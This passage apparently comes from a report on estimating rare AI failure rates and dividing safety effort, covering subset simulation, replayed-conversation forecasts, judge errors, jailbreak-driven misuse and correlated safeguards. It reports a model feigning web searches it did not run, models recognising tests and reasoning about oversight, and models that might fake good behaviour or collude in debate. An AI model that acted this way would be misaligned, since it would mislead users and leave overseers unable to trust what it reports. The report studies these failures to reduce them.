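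RareTrap then has to find the severe responses, and for this it uses subset simulation, which, like Parulekar and Liu's staged method, multiplies the chances of getting from one stage to the next. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_m | F_(m−1)).

The procedure starts with 1,000 random prompts and sets the first threshold so that a tenth of the responses reach it. It keeps those 100 prompts and makes small random changes to the numbers behind them that preserve the Gaussian distribution. If the changed prompt's response still reaches the threshold, the procedure keeps the change; otherwise it counts the old prompt again. Nine such steps from each of the 100 prompts, together with the originals, give a new set of 1,000 that all reach the first threshold. The procedure then sets the next threshold at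 the top tenth of this set and repeats these steps until the threshold reaches the target.

For example, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning writes at least 20,000 tokens in reply to such a prompt. In the first set, a tenth of the responses reached 2,035 tokens. Among prompts whose responses were at least that long, a tenth reached 3,652, and among those, 13.1% reached 20,000. Multiplying the three shares gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.131, or 0.00131, from 2,800 runs of the model. Direct sampling with the same number of runs would have found three or four such responses on average.

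The researchers studied two failure modes, over-long output and repetition. They scored repetition by computing the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences in a response that are distinct, multiplying the three shares, and subtracting the product from 1. They counted a score of 0.99 or more as severe. Both failures waste computing power, which can be costly, but neither is a catastrophe. The researchers do not present the probabilities as rates that users will see.

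Each openly available model was tested with two surrogate sets of prompts. Only the prompts differ within each pair of rows below, so the difference in results comes from them.

| Model tested | Source of the embeddings | Over-long output | Repetition | More likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.131% | 5.73% | Repetition, by 44 times |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.668% | 0.614% | About equal |
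| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.21% | 4.96% | Over-long output, by 1.5 times |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.63% | 0.0878% | Over-long output, by 98 times |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.394% | 0.605% | Repetition, by 1.5 times |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B itself | 0.331% | 0.041% | Over-long output, by 8 times |

A developer of Nemotron-3.5-Lightning who used the first surrogate would conclude that repetition is by far the more common problem, but with the second would see no difference worth acting on. For Qwen3.8-27B, over-long output ranks first with both surrogates, but its lead grows from almost nothing with the first to a factor of 98 with the second. Neither surrogate is more correct, since users don't send either kind of prompt.

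Some of these differences could be noise. When Eshra and colleagues raised the length threshold for Qwen3-14B from 20,000 to 32,768 tokens, the estimate rose from 0.39% to 0.76%. The true probability can't have risen, because every response that reaches the higher threshold has already passed the lower one. Sampling noise, or a fresh draw of the random matrices, must explain the near doubling. A 1.5-fold lead is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but noise of that size can't easily explain why a 44-fold lead would disappear.

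Less obvious choices, such as prompt length, also change the ranking. With Qwen3-14B's own embeddings, over-long output was eight times as likely as repetition when prompts were 40 tokens long, but repetition was 1.5 times as likely as over-long output when they were 80 tokens long. The formula that turns random numbers into prompts can matter even more. On Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B, a simpler formula that ignores the arrangement of the embeddings gave a median response of 592 tokens, and 95% of responses were shorter than about 850. With RareTrap's formula and the same random numbers, more than half of the responses reached the limit of about 20,000 tokens.

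Eshra and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every such distribution, and that using the same surrogate throughout allows a fair comparison between models. This is reasonable for detecting a weakness or checking that two models face the same test. It does not help set priorities, because the choice of surrogate determines which weakness looks bigger, and the method gives no basis for choosing one surrogate over another.

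The probabilities seem sound for the populations they describe. In each of four settings, the researchers repeated RareTrap five times, and the average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only within the range these checks cover. They also warn that ties, such as many responses of the same length, can bias the estimates. In one setting with Qwen3-14B, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row, and the paper reports no probability for that setting after 5,500 runs.

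### Replayed conversations

An alternative is to test on messages that users really sent. Williams and colleagues did this to predict ChatGPT's misbehaviour, using a method called deployment simulation. They took a random sample of user messages from conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after each sampled message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged whether the reply fell into any of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as fabricating facts, lying about the use of tools or encouraging a user's delusions. The share of replies in each category was the forecast. After the release, the researchers applied the same judge to the new model's real replies and compared the results with the forecast.

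OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs ten times in 100,000 replies would be about seven or 15. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but after the model's release and after improving the method. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

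The forecasts were accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. The seven categories with the highest forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also the seven most common in its traffic, at rates from 39 to 322 per 100,000 replies. The order among the rarer categories was less reliable. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Calculator hacking ranked 19th of 20 in the forecast but eighth in the traffic, so a developer who worked down the forecast list would have left it until almost the end.

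A developer could have done about as well without the simulation, by assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored both approaches by how probable they made the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, so the result did not support their hypothesis that it would beat the old rates (p = 0.66). The rank correlation with the observed rates, calculated from the published figures, is 0.83 for the simulation's forecast and 0.88 for GPT-5.2's rates, where 1 means an identical order. With 20 categories, that difference is too small to favour either.

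The simulation was more useful where behaviour had changed. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the two models, but in only three of the other nine. Developers most need warning of large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

The factor of 21 came mainly from the test environment, not from the age of the conversations. Williams and colleagues showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should reproduce the observed rates if the simulation is faithful. They calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the use of old conversations. But when a model uses tools, the tools' results are also inputs, and an unrealistic browser makes those inputs unrealistic even if every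 user message is real.

Agents make this harder because a single coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, then asked a third model to pick the real session from a pair. With a basic simulator, the third model picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and live services with read-only access.

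Results also depend on which real conversations are used. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Switching between sets of real conversations thus reduced accuracy much less than changing RareTrap's surrogate did, although the two comparisons cover different behaviours and most of those in ChatGPT are not extreme. The population of conversations also shifts over time. For a typical category, a single model's misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, though changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain part of this.

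### Realism against reach

Testing on realistic inputs is a poor way to find very rare failures, because replaying conversations is a form of direct sampling. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages.

RareTrap finds extreme outputs in at most a few thousand runs, partly because subset simulation is efficient and partly because garbled prompts make such outputs much easier to find. The lowest probability in the study is about 23 in 100,000, for replies of at least 6,000 tokens from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half of the categories in GPT-5.4's traffic were rarer than that. RareTrap's inputs therefore help it find severe behaviour but don't show how rare that behaviour is in normal use. Eshra and colleagues report that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts they sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which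 gives some idea of how far the prompts are from ordinary requests.

Hard prompts taken from real conversations are a compromise, but they also distort the ranking of failure modes, as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts did for violence and sexual content. OpenAI warns in its safety documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent those in average traffic.

A model may also behave differently on artificial inputs because it recognises them as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of records in each group of conventional tests. In tests for scheming or cheating, monitors found it reasoning about how its work would be overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real traffic. If a model behaves better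 when an input looks like a test, some failures will look rarer than they are. This would probably affect estimates for deception more than those for accidental deletions, which could change how the two rank. RareTrap's prompts can also look like tests. In one response, Qwen3.5-9B guessed that the user was testing how it handles gibberish.

Combining the two approaches might detect rarer failures than either could alone. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from the kinds of conversation where failures are likely and then correcting for the excess, as importance sampling does. The correction is simple if the developer knows how common each kind of conversation is. Suppose 0.1% of coding sessions involve a user's only copy of some data, and the agent destroys the data in one of every 10,000 such sessions. Testing 100,000 of these sessions would reveal about ten failures, and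 multiplying the failure rate by 0.001 gives one in ten million for all sessions. Direct sampling would take about 100 million sessions to find ten.

The method depends on knowing which sessions are risky. If the agent also destroys data in sessions that seemed safe, the estimate will be too low. Old conversations also contain no examples of tools that the new model will be the first to have, so no way of sampling them will reveal failures that depend on those tools. Subset simulation needs small random changes that turn one input into another from the same population, which is easy with a list of random numbers but much harder with a real conversation.

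### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

Realistic inputs don't help if the judge is wrong too often. If the true failure probability is p, the judge catches a share s of real failures, and it wrongly flags a share a of harmless outputs, then the measured rate is

m = s · p + a · (1 − p).

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 outputs, and a judge catches every case but wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, the measured rate is 0.00101, about 100 times the true rate.

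Such errors can hide or reverse the order of two failure modes. With the same judge, a failure ten times as common would have a measured rate of 0.0011, only 9% higher. If the judge wrongly flagged two harmless outputs in 1,000 for the rarer failure and one in 1,000 for the more common failure, the rarer one would appear almost twice as common. No estimator discussed so far corrects this, because importance sampling and subset simulation estimate the probability that the judge flags an output, whether or not the flag is correct.

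The developer can try to correct the measured rate by rearranging the formula:

p = (m − a)/(s − a).

This works only if a, the false-alarm rate, is known very precisely. In the example, a 10% error in a is 0.0001, which is ten times the probability that the developer wants to know. Even reducing the error to 1% would take about 10,000 observed false alarms, and so about ten million outputs already known to be harmless. Having people check everything the judge flags, about 1,010 outputs per million, takes far less work. Accurate reviewers will remove the false alarms, but they won't find the failures that the judge missed. A judge that catches 90% of leaked addresses and 50% of wrongful deletions will make leaks look 1.8 times as common, relative to deletions, as they really are.

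OpenAI's judge must be far more accurate than the one in this example, at least in some categories. Williams and colleagues measured extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. A judge with one false alarm in 1,000 would have flagged about 100. We can't tell from these figures how many of the 4.6 were real. The agreement between forecasts and later traffic doesn't resolve this, because the same judge labelled both and would have made similar mistakes each time. For some categories, including fabricated facts, the judge also reads the model's private reasoning, which outside auditors usually can't see. If a future model's reasoning became harder to follow, its measured rate could fall even if its behaviour stayed the same.

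Mistakes of this kind occur in practice. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one test score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, although its policies allow such translations. Such a mistake affects only one category, so it can move that category up the list by itself.

RareTrap avoids most of this by judging responses with a formula, but this limits it to behaviours that a formula can measure. The cut-off can also produce odd results. Eshra and colleagues show a response in which Qwen3.5-9B kept returning to the question of whether to mention one more thing until it hit the length limit. It scored 0.9899 for repetition, just below the threshold of 0.99. A reply from GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.991 because it repeated the word "Short" many times, although it stopped after 636 tokens with a sensible request for clarification. The first response therefore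 counted as acceptable and the second as severe repetition, though most people would probably have judged them the other way round.

### Users who choose their inputs to cause harm

Everything so far assumes that the share of each input, D(x), stays the same whatever the model does. This is roughly true for accidents, since people don't ask an agent to tidy their photographs more often because it sometimes deletes them. But people who want a model to cause harm try one request after another, keep what works and may share it, so D(x) depends on the model.

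Suppose a jailbreak does not appear in last month's traffic, so replaying those conversations gives its failure mode a rate of zero. Someone then publishes the jailbreak, and 10,000 people try it the next month with a 10% success rate. The model produces about 1,000 harmful answers, even though neither the model nor the judge has changed. If the developer blocks that jailbreak, many of the same people will look for another, so a measurement from the month of the attack would also be out of date.

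The traffic that OpenAI replays may also miss some of these people. For privacy or technical reasons, Williams and colleagues leave out temporary chats, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and chats from users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A careful criminal has good reason to use the models in one of these ways.

An average over ordinary inputs is a poor guide to the risk of misuse. That risk depends more on whether a determined person can find an input that works, how long the search takes and how many people would try. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without any intent to deceive can raise the estimated probability of a harmful answer by many orders of magnitude, so someone who rewords it to get a harmful answer may need few attempts. Forecasts of the worst query, like those by Jones and colleagues, are more relevant to misuse,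 but they still treat future queries as random draws from a known population, while an attacker is more like an opponent in a game, choosing queries to make the model fail.

A developer whose list of failure modes includes both accidents and misuse will have trouble comparing their rates. The developer can estimate the rate of accidental deletions by replaying sessions, but estimating an equivalent rate for help with weapons would require predicting how many people will attempt it and how well they will adapt. OpenAI says that adversarial testing, red-teaming and targeted analysis of rare risks remain necessary alongside its simulation, but these methods do not produce a failure rate per use that the developer could compare with the rate for deletions.

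## How estimates are turned into a division of effort

Even if a developer has chosen a reference distribution and has a usable failure probability for every failure mode on its list, it can't decide from these probabilities alone where the next month of work should go. A one-in-a-million failure might waste a user's afternoon or shut down a hospital, and a month of work might almost eliminate one failure and barely affect another.

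### The allocation rule

The *expected harm* of failure mode i is the number of uses, times the probability of failure per use, times the harm per failure:

H_i = n · p_i · h_i.

This puts all harms in one unit so that the developer can add them up, which is a debatable step. Let x_i be the effort spent on failure mode i, in researcher-months, and let H_i(x_i) be the expected harm that remains afterwards. With a budget of X months and m failure modes, the developer wants to minimise

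H_1(x_1) + H_2(x_2) + … + H_m(x_m), where x_1 + x_2 + … + x_m = X and no x_i is negative.

The fall in expected harm from one more unit of effort is the *marginal risk reduction*, −H_i′(x_i). Suppose the last day spent on false claims about tool use removed 1,000 units of harm, and another day on destroyed files would remove 3,000. Moving that day would remove about 2,000 more units for the same budget, so the original split was not the best one. Such gains run out only when the marginal risk reduction is the same for every failure mode that gets any effort. If λ is this common value, the best split satisfies

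−H_i′(x_i) = λ wherever x_i > 0, and −H_i′(x_i) ≤ λ wherever x_i = 0.

λ is also roughly what one more month of budget would be worth, which is useful to know when deciding whether to hire.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A developer expects one billion uses of an agent and has ten researcher-months to divide among three failure modes. Putting x months of work into a failure mode reduces its expected harm from H to H·e^(−kx), so each month removes the same share of the remaining harm. That share is about 39% for false claims about tool use, 26% for destroyed files and 2% for the hospital shutdown.

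| Failure mode | Probability per use (p) | Harm per failure | Expected harm (H) | k per month | Initial reduction per month (kH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: false claims about tool use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 50,000 |
| B: destroyed user files | 1 in 10 million | 2,000 | 200,000 | 0.3 | 60,000 |
| C: a hospital network shut down | 1 in 10 billion | 10 million | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 20,000 |

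The marginal risk reduction starts at kH, which is highest for destroyed files, so work should begin there. This holds even though destroyed files are not the most likely failure, the most harmful, or the one with the largest expected harm. After about 0.6 months, further work on either destroyed files or false claims about tool use would reduce risk equally, and the developer should divide its time between the two. The hospital shutdown accounts for 77% of the expected harm, but it should get no time until the other two have had about 5.5 months between them. A developer with a budget of only five months should therefore spend none of it on the shutdown.

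For the full ten months, setting k_i H_i e^(−k_i x_i) equal to λ gives

x_i = ln(k_i H_i / λ) / k_i.

The three efforts add up to ten months when λ is about 18,400.

| Split | A (months) | B (months) | C (months) | Expected harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 280,000 |
| Equal shares | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 272,000 |
| In proportion to H | 0.8 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 248,000 |
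| Everything on B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 190,000 |
| Everything on C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 181,000 |
| Everything on A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 99,000 |

An equal split requires no estimates, yet it does almost as well as the best split and better than a split in proportion to expected harm. This is partly because all three failure modes deserve some work. If the list also included 17 failure modes with negligible harm, an equal split would give each of the 20 half a month and remove only about 60,000 units. In a case like this, estimates are useful mainly for identifying the failure modes that can be ignored, and the exact split among the rest matters much less.

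Equalizing marginal returns gives the best split only if returns diminish. Suppose reducing the risk of the hospital failure took a ten-month project that achieved nothing until it was finished and then halved the risk. A developer who applied the rule month by month would never start, because the first month would have no return. But the finished project would remove 500,000 units, far more than any split in the table, so the developer has to compare such projects as wholes.

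The small k for the hospital failure might also describe only one way of reducing the risk, such as further training. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) breaks risk down into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, each of which can be reduced separately. The developer could keep the agent off hospital networks, which reduces exposure without changing the model. If a month of work on access controls halved the expected harm from hospital shutdowns, it would reduce expected harm by more than the best split does in ten months.

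Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that returns don't diminish much for the worst risks. They count reliability in "nines", so a system that works 99.99% of the time has four, and each additional nine cuts the probability of failure tenfold. For a catastrophe that would end civilisation, they measure the expected time until it happens. Each nine makes that time ten times as long, so they argue that a later nine is worth as much effort as an earlier one. The allocation rule instead counts harm over a fixed number of uses, so the first tenfold cut removes 90% of the original expected harm and the next removes only 9%. Under either measure, a tenfold cut takes ln(10)/k months, which is 4.6 months for false claims about tool use and 115 for the hospital shutdown.

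### How far work lowers a risk

The division of effort depends on k about as much as on p. If work on the hospital failure were half as effective, its share of the ten months would fall from 4.1 months to 0.8, and if it were twice as effective, its share would rise to 6.8. Halving or doubling p instead would give almost the same shares, 0.7 and 7.4 months. Tail estimators measure p and give no information about k.

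The best recent evidence on k comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents did the research. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to an openly available model and checked how much the model's safety scores improved. In one experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in GLM-4-32B. Petri, an auditing tool that uses one language model to provoke another, tested each new version in 548 adversarial conversations, and a judge model scored the results.

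The best version that passed the researchers' checks closed 53.7% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one for sexual content, but only 9.4% for harmful uplift (help that makes a user more able to do harm). If both gaps had shrunk exponentially over the week, k would be nearly eight times as large for sexual content. A developer who assumed that the same effort reduces every failure mode equally could therefore be far off.

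These figures are not the k used in the allocation rule, because they measure average severity in conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, not the probability of a rare severe failure in use. The agents were also free to concentrate on some kinds of misbehaviour, so the figures may partly reflect which kinds they focused on.

The result for harmful uplift also depended on how many refusals of harmless requests the researchers would accept. The highest-scoring version closed 43.2% of that gap, but they rejected it because it refused too many. A developer therefore has to decide how much usefulness it will give up before k has a single value.

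Returns fell over time in these experiments, but less smoothly than an exponential curve. The agents' combined score on GLM-4-32B reached 11.2 within two hours, 17.1 by the end of the first day and 21.6 on the last day. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, it reached 38.7 by the third day, and 112 more attempts over the next 80 hours produced nothing better.

The value of k also depends on which methods are available. One example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In a small model, agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) closed at most 6.0% of the gap, while agents free to use any training method closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference suggests that a developer should expect k to change whenever someone invents a better method.

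Measuring k on a narrow test can be badly misleading. In another experiment, agents tried to stop a model from following instructions hidden in the material it was reading. The agents closed 70.9% of the gap on the one benchmark the researchers used to score them, but only 2.0% on a related benchmark. On a second related benchmark the figure was −11.9%, meaning the model got worse.

Human effort also helped more with some kinds of misbehaviour than others. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to propose training methods against seven kinds, allowing up to eight hours per idea. For three of the seven, no proposal improved every benchmark without harming the model's general abilities. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so the results probably understate what they could do in a month.

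A developer could estimate k by running the same short research programme on each failure mode. Chen and colleagues put the model fees for one agent at about $4 an hour, so their standard run of five agents for up to 48 hours would cost up to about $1,000, excluding training hardware. That is cheap compared with months of researchers' time. But agents need a test score to improve, and Chen and colleagues say that some failures, including rare ones, lack such a score. They suggest using tail estimates to provide it. Until someone does, the evidence on k comes from failures common enough for an ordinary benchmark to detect.

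According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), automated research can also produce convincing results that contain serious errors neither people nor AI systems notice. Such an error would make the research look more successful than it was and k look too large, so the developer would put effort where it does little good.

### Importance measures from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long had to decide which parts of a plant deserve most attention. They often start from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to an unwanted outcome, and then use *importance measures* to rank the faults. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, trace one of these measures to a 1969 proposal by the mathematician Zygmunt Birnbaum.

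Take an agent that tidies photographs, and let the top event be the permanent loss of photographs the user wanted. In each session, the agent deletes wanted photographs with probability 0.001, and the backup fails to restore them with probability 0.01. Photographs are lost if both faults occur. They are also lost if the agent reformats the drive that holds both the originals and the backup, which has a probability of 0.000002. Assuming the faults are independent, the probability of loss is

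Q = 1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.01)(1 − 0.000002) ≈ 0.000012,

or 12 in a million sessions.

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of faults that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has two: deletion together with backup failure, and reformatting alone. In the table, Q(1_i) is the probability of loss if fault i is certain to happen, and Q(0_i) is the probability of loss if fault i never happens.

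| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Deletion | Backup failure | Reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | Q(1_i) − Q(0_i), which equals ∂Q/∂q_i | How strongly does the risk respond to a small change in this fault's probability? | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Fussell-Vesely | Probability, given a loss, that a minimal cut set containing i occurred | How much of the present risk involves this fault? | 83% | 83% | 17% |
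| Risk achievement worth | Q(1_i)/Q | How many times higher would the risk be if this fault were certain? | 830 | 84 | 83,000 |
| Risk reduction worth | Q/Q(0_i) | By what factor would the risk fall if this fault never happened? | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |

Birnbaum's measure and risk achievement worth rank reformatting far ahead, because nothing else has to go wrong for it to cause a loss. The other two measures rank it last because it is so rare. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) explains that risk reduction worth helps engineers decide what to improve, while risk achievement worth helps them decide what to keep reliable. A developer who used risk achievement worth to choose a new safety project would probably pick reformatting, although eliminating it would reduce the risk by only a sixth. The measure is better suited to deciding which existing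 safeguards to protect.

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) and risk reduction worth (RRW) usually rank faults in the same order. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) relates them by RRW = 1/(1 − FV), so a fault involved in 83% of the risk has an RRW of about 6.

None of the four measures includes the effect of work. If q_i is the probability of fault i and x_i is the effort spent on it, the marginal risk reduction is Birnbaum's measure times the rate at which effort lowers q_i:

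−∂Q/∂x_i = (∂Q/∂q_i) · (−dq_i/dx_i).

If each month of work removes a share k_i of the fault's probability, it lowers the risk by k_i · q_i · ∂Q/∂q_i. Haugen and Rausand call the product of the last two factors the improvement potential, which is how much the risk would fall if the fault never happened. Birnbaum's measure is therefore the right guide when a month of work lowers every fault's probability by the same amount, and improvement potential is the right guide when it lowers every probability by the same percentage. PTC's software manual *Reliability Importance Analysis* also gives the first condition.

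Neither condition is likely to hold for AI failures. In the fault tree, deletion and backup failure have the same improvement potential, but if a month of training made wrongful deletions 5% rarer and a month of engineering halved backup failures, the engineering would remove ten times as much risk. PTC similarly warns against basing such decisions on importance measures alone, since slightly improving a jet engine's turbine blade is likely to cost far more than improving a rubber seal.

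The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the nuclear regulator, raised further problems in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). One scheme it described gave a component top priority if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeded 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeded 2. Other schemes used different cut-offs, and the committee said nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of reactor damage. It preferred to calculate how each possible decision would change the risk, where feasible. For an AI developer, that would mean comparing expected harm with and without a proposed project, as the allocation rule does.

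The committee also pointed out that components that look unimportant individually can matter as a group. If 50 rare faults each contribute 0.4% of the risk, each falls below the 0.005 (0.5%) cut-off, but a single project that fixed all 50 would remove about 20% of the risk.

### Fixes that serve several failure modes

The allocation rule as stated assumes that work on one failure mode does not affect the others. But in Chen and colleagues' week-long run on GLM-4-32B, 116 of the 340 versions they scored improved on all ten kinds of misbehaviour. On the larger model, 141 of 227 versions did.

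Improving a model in other ways can also make a serious problem worse. Harmful uplift got worse in 135 of the 340 versions of GLM-4-32B, more often than any other kind of misbehaviour. Most of these changes were small, but a small percentage increase in a failure mode with very large expected harm could cancel the benefit of fixing several minor ones.

The developer can allow for this by dividing effort among projects instead of failure modes. If y_j is the effort spent on project j, its marginal risk reduction is the sum of its effects on every failure mode:

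−(∂H_1/∂y_j + ∂H_2/∂y_j + … + ∂H_m/∂y_j).

In the invented example, suppose three months of work would produce a check that asks the user before the agent does anything irreversible. The check would remove 40% of the expected harm from destroyed files (80,000 units) and 5% of the expected harm from hospital shutdowns (50,000 units), for a total of 130,000 units. Three months of work aimed only at destroyed files would remove about 119,000 units. A developer who compared the two projects only by their effect on destroyed files would reject the check, even though it removes more harm overall.

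Some safety work has no obvious place on a list of failure modes. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety culture, monitoring tools and the resources of safety teams influence many failures indirectly, and that requiring each piece of work to be directly linked to a failure mode leaves these factors out. They don't offer a way to estimate these indirect effects. Without one, a developer who divides the whole budget by formula would give this work nothing.

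### Protections and projects that fail together

Two projects can overlap, so doing both achieves much less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a developer can afford two of three protections against destroyed files. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning stops 60% of cases. A cheaper version stops 55%, all of which the original also stops. A filter on dangerous commands stops 40%, independently of the monitors. If the developer ranked the protections by their separate effects, it would choose the two monitors, which together stop 60%. The original monitor and the filter would together stop 76% (1 − 0.4 × 0.6).

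Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues more generally that scoring projects and funding them from the top down fails to maximise the benefit when their risk reductions are uncertain and correlated. In that case, if one project reduces risk less than expected, others probably will too. He concludes that this problem affects ranking systems used in homeland security, environmental protection and computer security.

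For example, suppose a funder can support two of three projects. Two of them rely on the same unproven technique, so they succeed or fail together, and each has a 50% chance of removing 100,000 units of harm. The third uses a different technique and has an independent 50% chance of removing 90,000. If the funder picks the projects with the highest expected reductions, it will choose the two that share a technique, with a combined expected reduction of 100,000 and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Replacing one of them with the third project lowers the expected reduction to 95,000 but also lowers the chance of achieving nothing to 25%.

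A developer who cares only about expected harm should still choose the two related projects, because correlation between the projects' benefits does not change their expected total. Cox measures benefit by expected utility, which can favor the more varied pair by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. His objection to the allocation rule is therefore weaker when the projects address separate harms. When they protect against the same harm, as the monitors do, ranking them can lead to the wrong choice even for a developer who cares only about expected harm.

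Cox recommends choosing a whole portfolio of projects at once. Twenty candidate projects can form about a million portfolios, which a computer can compare quickly. Estimating how the projects interact is harder, since 20 projects form 190 pairs.

A fault tree can also mislead when failures share a cause. Politecnico di Milano's lecture notes *Importance Measures* (2025) list independent components among the assumptions of Birnbaum's measure. When similar components fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common cause failure, and NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* warns that this defeats the purpose of having a spare. In the photograph example, an agent that can delete the originals may also have permission to damage the backup. If the backup failed after 5% of wrongful deletions instead of 1%, the probability of losing photographs would rise from 12 to 52 in a million sessions,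 with the deletion and reformatting rates unchanged.

Developers who rely on several alignment techniques at once face the same problem. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the chance of all the techniques failing together depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. If some condition makes all ten fail at once in 1% of cases, the chance of total failure is at least 1%, which is 100 million times higher than if they were independent. Adding an eleventh protection with the same weakness would not reduce that 1%.

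Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and asked whether each would break down under seven general conditions. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training and share nearly all their weaknesses:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs
- a version of this that uses ratings from another AI model
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model

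The first could fail once models became so capable that people could no longer judge their outputs, and the other two could fail if capabilities jumped suddenly from one model to the next. All three could fail if models learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing one. A developer who spread effort evenly over these three would have much less protection than they might expect from having three.

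Debate and representation engineering are the most complementary pair that Dung and Mai identify among techniques of moderate cost. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is faking good behaviour. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Early deception could make it fail, but collusion between debaters would not affect it. Both techniques could still fail if a model generalised from its training in dangerous ways, and nobody had yet shown debate working in a highly capable general system.

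Dung and Mai advise that research should often favour a technique whose failures are unrelated to those of existing ones, even if it fails more often. Suppose an existing protection fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance, so it is the better addition despite being less reliable on its own.

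This advice is sound if the correlations are known, but Dung and Mai did not measure any. They judged by argument whether each technique was vulnerable to each condition, gave no probabilities for the conditions and called the analysis highly exploratory. Techniques judged to have the same weakness might fail on different inputs in practice. A developer could check by running two protections on the same inputs and counting how often both fail. If each misses one failure in 1,000 and they fail independently, both will miss about one in a million. A joint rate of one in 10,000 would show a strong shared cause. Counting joint failures would take very large tests, so the developer would probably have to estimate this tail probability too, using the judge to look for cases in which both protections failed.

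## How errors in the estimates distort the division of effort

In the invented example, the developer assigned 4.1 of the ten researcher-months to the hospital shutdown because it estimated the shutdown's probability at one in 10 billion uses. With an estimate ten times lower, it would have assigned no months to the shutdown, 3.5 to false claims about tool use and 6.5 to destroyed files. With an estimate ten times higher, it would have assigned all ten months to the shutdown.

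### How much error the division can bear

The cost of a wrong estimate depends on the true probability. The table gives the expected harm removed by each of the three plans.

| True probability of a shutdown per use | Plan if the estimate is 1 in 100 billion | Plan if the estimate is 1 in 10 billion | Plan if the estimate is 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 254,000 | 209,000 | 18,000 |
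| 1 in 10 billion | 254,000 | 280,000 | 181,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 254,000 | 984,000 | 1,813,000 |
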